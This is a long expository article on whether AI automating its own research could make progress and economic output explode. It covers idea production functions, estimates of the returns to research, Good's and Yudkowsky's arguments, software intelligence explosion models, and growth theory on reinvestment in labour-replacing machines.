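# Recursive self-improvement as a forecast of explosive growth: what it assumes, what it leaves out and how it is tested

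## What "infinite output" means and the mathematics behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation helps build the next, each advance may speed up the one after it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Economists have since expressed the idea in equations, and in some of them economic output becomes infinite on a date that can be calculated.

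The forecast that AI will make the economy grow without limit rests on three claims:

- AI systems improve AI research.
- That improvement runs away, so that progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or chips.
- Unlimited AI capability becomes unlimited economic output.

These can fail separately. An AI company may get real help from its models and still see progress slow, because every new algorithm is harder to find than the last. AI systems may rapidly improve algorithms but barely change house-building or nursing. Output could even grow explosively without self-improving AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) presents a model in which machines take over enough ordinary tasks in production and research that incomes reach infinity in finite time.

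### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Some of the disagreement about these claims is only about what "recursive self-improvement" means. The Alignment Forum's *recursive self improvement*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for AI safety research, restricts the term to improvements in a system's ability to improve itself, which excludes a system that only gets better at its job. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted recent uses of the term by how strongly AI models must feed back into making better models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any such feedback. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic require the whole process to run without people.

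Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on how it is defined. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI building itself, and used the term for AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark applied the term to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote, "We are not there yet". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Clark as since distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies speeds up and the gains compound.

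Neither version specifies how fast AI would improve. Clark told Axios that he saw a more than 60 percent chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That is a forecast about autonomy, and a successor could still take as long to build without people as with them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) replaces the term with four narrower ones for technical purposes.

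| Term | Meaning in Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today goes back into it as an input tomorrow. |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. |
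| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

Feedback loops are common. Engineers design computer chips on computers, and nobody expects that alone to produce infinite output. Automatability is a much stronger condition, but it does not imply that companies will replace their researchers, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in the job. It also does not imply that progress will accelerate, because a laboratory staffed entirely by AI could progress more and more slowly if its subject became hard enough.

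### Production functions and elasticities

To see what separates these cases one needs a little growth theory. A production function is a formula that gives the output from a given set of inputs. The textbook version has output Y, capital K (machines, buildings) and labour L. One common form is

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

Doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because the new machines have no new workers to run them.

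The exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed, so one percent more capital here brings a third of a percent more output. On a graph with logarithmic axes the elasticity is the slope of the line. (The elasticity of substitution is a different quantity, which measures how easily one input replaces another.)

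Technology needs a production function of its own, because people make new technology out of research effort and the technology they already have. Growth economists call this the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which new technology arrives, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. In the AI case, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

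The exponent λ captures the loss from duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Two teams may work on the same idea, or one may have to wait for another's result. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of new ideas by 41 percent. The loss appears to be large. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs.

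The exponent β captures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the equation into one for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, a constant research staff produces constant percentage growth forever. If β is one, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate the same staff can produce. A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues review evidence that β is clearly above zero for traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors.

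Steady progress therefore requires ever more research effort. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the growth of R^λ offsets the decline in A^(−β), which happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio, usually written r, is called the returns to research. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is one half, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains technology growth of 2 percent a year, and if research effort stops growing, technology growth slows.

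### One equation with three outcomes

Now let the product of research feed back into research. The simplest equation of this kind has a single quantity y, which could be the capability of an AI system, and a rate of improvement that depends on how large y already is:

dy/dt = y^(1+ε), with y = 1 at the start

The elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to y is 1+ε, so ε measures how far that elasticity lies above or below one. When ε is zero the solution is ordinary exponential growth, y = e^t. For any other value it is

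y = (1 − εt)^(−1/ε)

With ε = −0.1 this becomes (1 + 0.1t)^10. With ε = 0.1 it becomes 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10, and at t = 10 the denominator is zero.

| Time t | y if ε = −0.1 | y if ε = 0 | y if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

A growth path that becomes infinite at a definite date is called a finite-time singularity. Here, a very small change in the exponent produces one, though the change has little effect at first. At t = 1, each column differs from the next by about 5 percent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology, so someone fitting curves to early data would have trouble telling the three paths apart.

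In all three columns, y also grows without limit. Even with ε = −0.1, it eventually exceeds any given number, although its growth rate falls to half the starting value by t = 10. "Unlimited growth" in this literal sense is therefore a weak claim, and the disputed part of the forecast is the timing.

The timing of the singularity depends on the size of ε as well as its sign. Aghion, Jones and Jones solve the same equation and find that the singularity arrives at time 1/ε if y starts at one. With ε = 0.01, it arrives at t = 100. Ordinary exponential growth would have multiplied y by more than 10^43 by then, so a singularity from such a small positive ε is too remote to matter for planning.

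With ε = 0.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten units of time, which is where the infinity comes from. If the unit is a year, the first doubling takes eight months, the fiftieth about eight days and the hundredth about six hours. Ord (2026) objects to this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth cannot have a vertical asymptote unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Training runs and experiments take time in a real loop, but the differential equation omits this delay by letting each improvement act at once.

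### Putting AI into the research equation

The toy equation and the idea production function meet when AI systems do all the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest such model: on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms make it possible to run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Research effort R is then proportional to algorithmic efficiency A. Putting A in the place of R gives

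dA/dt = constant · A^(1+λ−β)

This is the toy equation with ε = λ − β. Progress explodes if λ is larger than β, which means r is greater than one, and slows down if r is less than one. This threshold exists only after automation. Before automation, technology grew r times as fast as the research effort, so no particular value of r was critical.

Since r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, researchers can in principle estimate it from past data before any laboratory automates its work. Epoch AI calls this the conventional model. The inference assumes that AI researchers would duplicate each other's work about as much as human researchers do, and that research needs no input besides researchers. Both assumptions are doubtful. Trammell and Korinek (2023) suggest in a later version of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that λ could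 be higher for AI, because extra resources could go into larger integrated systems instead of more separate brains.

Full automation is the extreme case. For partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of two feedback loops. The first runs directly from existing algorithms to new ones, and its strength is the exponent 1−β. The second, which they call the core feedback loop, runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and then to new algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities at each step. Progress accelerates by itself when the two strengths add up to more than one.

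As an invented example, suppose the direct loop has a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that one percent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems half a percent more capable, and that one percent more capability raises the flow of new algorithms by one percent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.5, and the two loops sum to 0.9. AI is improving AI research in this case, but progress still slows down unless someone adds people or chips. If one percent more capability instead raised the flow of new algorithms by 1.4 percent, the core loop would have a strength of 0.7, the sum would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate without more people or chips.

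Elasticities need not stay constant either. Suppose AI speeds up only one part of model training, say the code that makes chips run efficiently. The sum of the elasticities may exceed one while that code can still be improved, then drop below one when the other parts start to limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A measurement above one today would be important, but it would not establish that the acceleration will last.

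### Two kinds of explosion, and why neither reaches infinity

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list four things that AI could do to the growth rate of output. It could lower the rate, or it could cause a single, permanent increase, as the Industrial Revolution did when growth rose from near zero to more than two percent a year. The other two possibilities are growth explosions, which they classify using terms from Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in the right-hand column of the table.

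A Type I explosion can come from machines that build machines. If their design improves at a steady rate, each machine builds more copies per year than its predecessors did, and the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In the later version, Trammell and Korinek call this growth double-exponential and the Type II path hyperbolic. Ord considers faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote to be an important and neglected class.

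A Type I explosion never reaches infinite output, but it can be far ahead of a Type II explosion on any date that matters. The path y = e^(e^t − 1), which is Type I, starts at one with the same initial growth rate as the three paths in the table. At t = 5 it has reached about 10^64, while the path with ε = 0.1 has reached 1,024.

Trammell and Korinek observe that basic physics rules out both infinite output and exponential growth for ever. They take seriously the possibility that growth could resemble one of these paths for a while, until production runs into a limit such as land or energy that the equation left out because it had never, or not recently, been an important constraint. The model no longer applies at the point where it predicts infinite output. David Roodman, who in 2020 fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to the long history of world output, took a similar view of the explosion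 his curve projected. Cunningham quotes him as saying, "It wouldn’t reach infinity, but it could be big."

The equation can't be used to predict how large output would grow before it hit a limit, because it has no term for that limit. A limit reached after two doublings would hold output to four times its starting level, while one reached after forty would let it grow about a trillionfold.

Forecasters who want a testable claim therefore pick different finite thresholds. In the definitions Cunningham collected, the economist William Nordhaus dates a singularity from when growth passes 20 percent a year. Tom Davidson's 2021 report defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also use 30 percent but measure it against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a slump does not count. An economy growing at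 20 percent a year doubles in just under four years, and one growing at 30 percent doubles in a little over two and a half. In 2008, Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 15 years and thought that a singularity could cut this to between a week and a month.

Other economists define explosive growth by the shape of the curve. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as growth that is faster than exponential, however low the rate. Steady growth of 35 percent a year would not qualify, though it would under Davidson's 2021 definition. Only the 2026 definition would cover an economy whose growth rate rose from 2 to 4 percent over a century and kept rising. A forecast of "explosive growth" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author uses.

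### From capability to output

Unlike output, capability has no natural unit, and much of the evidence depends on two measures of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to score AI models on a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 differs by one point from Claude Opus 4.7 and by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

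METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50 percent probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, both on software tasks. METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail, so for Claude Mythos Preview it could report only "at least" 16 hours.

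Both measure what models can do on tests, so a further production function has to connect them with the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones divide all work into cognitive and physical tasks and let an AI improve itself at the cognitive ones according to the toy equation with a positive exponent, so that intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. The effect on output then depends on the production function. If production can do without physical tasks, output becomes infinite too. If physical tasks are essential, which the three economists consider uncontroversial, the direct effect on output may be modest.

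A superintelligent system might also make output explode indirectly, by finding ways to make physical work more productive. The three economists write down an equation in which physical productivity grows at a rate that rises with the system's intelligence. In that case physical productivity explodes as well, and so does output. They add that this equation may be wrong, since it requires that enough intelligence can overcome every physical constraint.

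## The case that automating AI research starts runaway progress

The best-known early argument for runaway AI progress takes up a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
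3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

Good said his conclusion held only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

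If such a machine can exist, the argument holds up well as far as its claim that better machines can follow. People designed the first machine, and it designs better than people do, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor is a better designer still, and the same reasoning applies to every later machine.

The paragraph doesn't justify "unquestionably", because nothing in it implies that each improvement is as large as the last, or as easy to find. Suppose the first redesign adds half of the original machine's intelligence, the next adds a quarter of it, the next an eighth, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, forever, but none would reach twice the intelligence of the original. Progress would also slow if the improvements stayed the same size but each took twice as long to find as the one before. If the first took a year, the tenth would take 512 years.

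In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument and named part of its missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Chalmers thought that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was later mildly disappointed that none of his 27 commentators had concentrated on it. The thesis rules out shrinking gains in intelligence from one system to the next, but it allows each gain to take longer than the last.

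*Against the singularity hypothesis* divides singularity hypotheses into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Good named the quantity and described the discontinuity, but he took the acceleration for granted.

### Yudkowsky's question about returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more. Yudkowsky called how much it gets back for what it puts in the return on cognitive reinvestment.

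His illustration was the first human-made critical fission reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The growth of the reaction in such a pile of uranium depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, which fission releases almost immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

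Yudkowsky set out three positions on what the equivalent of k might be for AI:

- **Below one.** Many search problems need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w). With w at 1,000 the return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and after that almost nothing changes.
- **Slightly above one.** The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would raise the growth rate gradually. Yudkowsky attributed this view, with some caution, to the economist Robin Hanson.
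- **Far above one.** Evolution did not need exponentially more time to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* than it had needed for the previous step. And humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could.

Yudkowsky argued for an explosion, but his evidence was indirect. He called the short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and a species under natural selection is only loosely comparable to a company's research staff. He wanted each side to write down its return curves next, so that historical data could prove some of them wrong.

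If his k stays constant above one, the reaction in a pile grows exponentially, which would count as steady progress in AI, whereas returns to research r above one make growth faster than exponential. The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons carries over to AI more directly. Yudkowsky used "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains without first building new chip factories, and most of the later work concerns that case.

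### From the research equation to a threshold

Eth and Davidson (2025) present the strongest modern version of the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed from then on, so only software can improve. Their definition of software covers algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the programs that developers build around a model. If progress keeps speeding up under these conditions, they call the result a software intelligence explosion.

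The argument begins with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the 18, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If that pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

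In both versions ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the last. The workforce also doubles each time, and progress runs away when the work needed grows more slowly than the workforce.

The idea production function gives the same result for any values of λ (duplicated work) and β (ideas getting harder to find). If research effort is proportional to the level of software A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Since r = λ/β, this last factor equals 2^(β(1−r)). It is below one, and doublings get shorter, exactly when r is above one.

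With β = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, small differences in r lead to very different paths.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

The durations in the bottom row form a geometric series that adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. According to the equation, software becomes infinitely good at that point.

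This example overstates the speed of the explosion, however. If β is one and r is 1.2, then λ must be 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the flow of ideas, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also take r to be 1.2 in their central case, but they estimate that doubling the AI workforce multiplies the pace of progress by only 2^0.3, or 1.23, because some work is duplicated and because the computing power available for experiments stays fixed. Each doubling then takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and the infinite series adds up to 29 years instead of 7.7. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but a forecaster needs λ and β separately to know how quickly.

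An r below one doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Eth and Davidson work through a case where r is 0.7, no work is duplicated and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software and chips combined.

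### The historical evidence for r

Eth and Davidson looked for r in data on human researchers. Most of their figures come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

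Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI. The computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI measured research effort by counting the people who published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning. The 90 percent range for the estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best of the data cannot rule out progress slowing down instead of running away. The head count is also a crude measure of effort, since the average researcher's productivity may have changed over the decade.

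The other rows are weaker evidence because the chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming methods do not depend on deep learning, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computing. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advised taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

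They then argue that efficiency data understate r. Better training methods also make AI systems more capable, which might double the figure, and improvements made after training might double it again. Their best guess for r is between about 1 and 4. They compare this with Davidson's earlier estimates for computer hardware, which were about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022.

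A more basic problem with the data is that researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing very fast, and that growth may explain some of the progress. Eth and Davidson reply that with more efficient software, each experiment also needs less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments.

Davidson and Houlden tried to allow for this and several other differences. They started from the image recognition figure and adjusted it five times.

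| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency also brings more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other improvements after training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware with easy discoveries to make (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

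The final r of 1.2 depends at least as much on these judgments as on the data. For the first adjustment, they had small machine-learning experiments that suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5, and they settled on 2. If the rest of the calculation is unchanged, using 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, which is the threshold, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

Davidson and Houlden treat r as very uncertain, allowing any value from 0.4 to 3.6, with equal probability for equal percentage changes. This puts about 58 percent of the probability above one, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance that progress initially accelerates.

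### How fast and how far

Even with r above one, software could not improve without limit in practice, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling. r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, until it reaches zero at the ceiling.

To estimate the ceiling, they compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning, and they suppose that training the first AI able to take over AI research will need about 10^28. Matching human efficiency would then be a ten-thousandfold gain. Human learning is itself far from perfect, since people spend much of their time on things unrelated to their jobs, teaching materials could be better, and the brain has to work within biological constraints. Allowing for this, they put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude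 (factors of ten) above the starting point.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. In a comment on the LessWrong version, one of its two authors agreed that the true uncertainty about the ceiling is far wider than the range they simulated. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

Davidson and Houlden also need to estimate how much automation would speed up AI progress at the start. They imagine an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems of the same ability that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Their formula implies that progress would speed up much less, by a factor of about 15, which is 2.8 from the extra researchers times 5.5 from the faster thinking. Five AI researchers in a survey gave answers that translate to a factor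 of 10 when asked about the total, and 28 when asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest discoveries.

They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. They measured results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate, attributing half of that progress to software and half to chips. (Three years separated OpenAI's GPT-2 from ChatGPT.) Software alone produced at least three years of progress within one year in about 60 percent of the runs, and at least ten years in about 20 percent. Training each new model from scratch takes time, which could slow progress, but the results hardly changed when they let companies use some of the software gains to shorten training runs. They assumed that nobody pauses to understand new systems,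 make them safe or assess legal risks.

With every parameter at its median, most of this speed comes from the one-time arrival of a huge AI workforce, and little comes from the feedback loop. The ceiling is 44 doublings away, and r drops below one after about eight of them, when software progress is only about 17 percent faster than it was at the start. Diminishing returns then slow progress, so software doubles about 26 times over the first year, compared with 32 times under a constant eightfold speed-up with no feedback. A full runaway requires a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

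### Two dated versions

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, nearly all of the acceleration comes from a one-time jump in the research workforce. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. A leading company could then run the equivalent of more than 100,000 times its human research staff and fit a decade of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. He also expected companies to keep building larger computing clusters, but did not count that growth towards the decade of progress. He accepted that computing power for experiments would not grow in step with the workforce, but expected the automated researchers to use it more efficiently.

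Much of that forecast would hold even if r were below one. Suppose algorithms have been improving by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, and research effort then jumps by a factor of 100,000 and stays there. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.625, r is only 0.8, yet the idea production function gives a gain of 3.8 orders of magnitude in the first year, or more than seven years of progress at the old rate. The doubtful assumption is the size of the jump. If experiments need chips, multiplying the number of researchers by 100,000 would multiply research effort by much less.

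*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, spreads the change over several steps. In the scenario, AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50 percent faster in early 2026. A "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, AI does most of the research by June, and in September a system far better than any human researcher speeds up progress about fiftyfold. The first step can already be checked because early 2026 has passed, but research without humans doesn't begin until 2027 in the scenario.

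In *AI 2027*, AI labour speeds up progress in algorithms but does not change the growth of computing power, which is forecast separately. Scarce computing power still limits the speed-up, which is why hundreds of thousands of fast-thinking copies achieve only a fiftyfold gain. The supplement on takeoff speed relies less on r than Davidson and Houlden do. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then adjusts for how much faster AI would make the work. Diminishing returns enter through those estimates of human time, so anyone disputing them has to argue about how many years people would need to invent a superhuman researcher.

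Davidson and Houlden converted the supplement's median forecast into years of progress, the unit they use. The forecast has eight months between the superhuman coder and a superintelligent AI researcher, which they count as six years of progress, and another five months to superintelligence in every cognitive field, which might be four years more. That makes ten years of progress in 13 months, and their model gives about a 20 percent chance of something faster. The conversion is very rough because it depends on a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about how much extra training computation would move a system up the ranks of human experts.

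## The case that reinvestment across the economy makes growth explode

The software argument is about whether better algorithms alone can keep AI progress speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Growth theory describes another route to explosive growth. If machines can do people's work, output can be reinvested in more machines, which produce more output. On this view, growth could explode even if r for software were below one.

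### Why a fixed workforce slows growth

Suppose the workforce L stays at one in the production function from earlier, Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3). Each year people invest 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out. An economy with one unit of capital produces one unit of output, invests 0.20 and loses 0.05, so its capital grows by 15 percent. With eight units of capital, it produces only two units of output, because the same workers are spread over eight times as many machines. It then invests 0.40 and loses 0.40, so it stops growing.

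Rich economies have kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek, in the September 2025 revision of their review, explain that this kind of technology matters so much today because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is no greater than one, so the scarcer input limits output. That input is labour, because it does not grow along with output as capital does.

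If the capital includes robots and AI systems that can do any worker's job, each unit of capital keeps producing one unit of output however many units there are. The same 20 percent investment rate then makes the economy grow by 15 percent a year indefinitely, or about a thousandfold in 50 years, without further invention. If better designs double what each machine produces, growth rises to 35 percent. Steady improvement in the machines therefore produces the Type I explosion described earlier.

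This can happen even if the machines never become cheap. As long as a machine that does a worker's job can be built at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build. People might save less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

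Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the same logic to explain economic history. Growth in world output sped up over the last 10,000 years because more output supported more people, who produced more goods and ideas. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates fell in richer countries, and extra output stopped leading to extra workers. Machines that replace labour would restore the link. Trammell and Korinek point out that the equations for a fully automated economy also describe the economy before birth rates fell, if people replace machines in them.

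A common objection is that land, minerals and energy would limit growth even if labour did not. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income, and their share isn't noticeably rising. Suppose capital could replace labour completely and had an exponent of 0.95, with the remaining 0.05 on a fixed stock of land. If general technology improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when the exponent on capital is one third and the workforce is fixed. The fixed stock of land keeps growth steady instead of accelerating, but growth is still more than ten times faster than before.

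That calculation assumes that capital can replace resources fairly easily. If it can't, output eventually grows only as fast as people or machines learn to use resources more efficiently, and growth may slow down again even with everything automated. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration before any such slowdown. Humanity still uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

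### Automating production and automating research

The review separates machines that make goods from machines that do research, and the results are very different.

| What machines take over | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Production only | The growth rate rises without bound (Type I), or settles at a much higher level if land is scarce |
| Research only | Anything from a slightly higher steady rate to infinite output in finite time (Type II), depending on the returns to research |
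| Both | Type II in most cases |

Research in this table means research across the whole economy, where returns are lower than in AI. Trammell and Korinek take r to be about one third, based on an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. If machines did all research but people still made the goods, an explosion would require r above one. With r at one third and the population growing by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

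Growth could be much faster in the short run. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. Automated research could also speed up the invention of machines that automate production, in which case a temporary burst of research would have a permanent effect.

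Other models give automated research a smaller role. In some, companies pay for research only because an invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. If AI made inventions arrive much faster, each would earn profits for a shorter time and companies would have less reason to fund research. Aghion, Jones and Jones construct a case in which partly automating research lowers growth.

Automating production as well as research makes an explosion much easier to reach, because better technology raises output, some of that output is reinvested in machines, and the machines do more research. If machines do all the research and α is the exponent on capital in production, growth is of Type II when r is greater than 1 − α. If r is one third, α must exceed two thirds. It is about one third today, so machines would have to take over much of production, but not all of it. If they took over all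 of it, α would be one and any positive r would be enough.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* bases the claim in its title on American data about productivity and spending on labour. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and official statistics attribute only 0.2 points of that to private research. Adding public research brings the contribution to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth, while capital accumulation accounts for around half. Employers spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so a technology that can replace workers has most of its market outside research. Epoch AI calls this scenario of broad automation a "general automation explosion" and thinks growth could become ten or more times faster than today.

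Those accounts may understate the effect of research, because its benefits spread to companies that didn't pay for it. If we credit research with all productivity growth apart from capital accumulation, as Bloom and colleagues do, a 1 percent rise in research spending raises output by about 0.3 percent. This is similar to the effect of capital and half that of labour, which still has the greatest effect.

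Epoch AI's forecast about the order of events has held up less well. Epoch AI expected AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, because researchers do much more than reason. Of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists, it judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. But AI research doesn't require lab work such as preparing tissue samples, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI research may already be much more automated than most other work, which would make a pure "production first" path unlikely.

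Simulations of the whole economy also tend to produce explosive growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes Epoch AI's GATE model, which combines automation with investment decisions and produces surges in growth more easily than expected. Such models include the same mechanism, reinvestment in machines that replace labour, so their results show how strong it is under given assumptions but are not separate evidence that it will operate.

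### Sectors that feed one another

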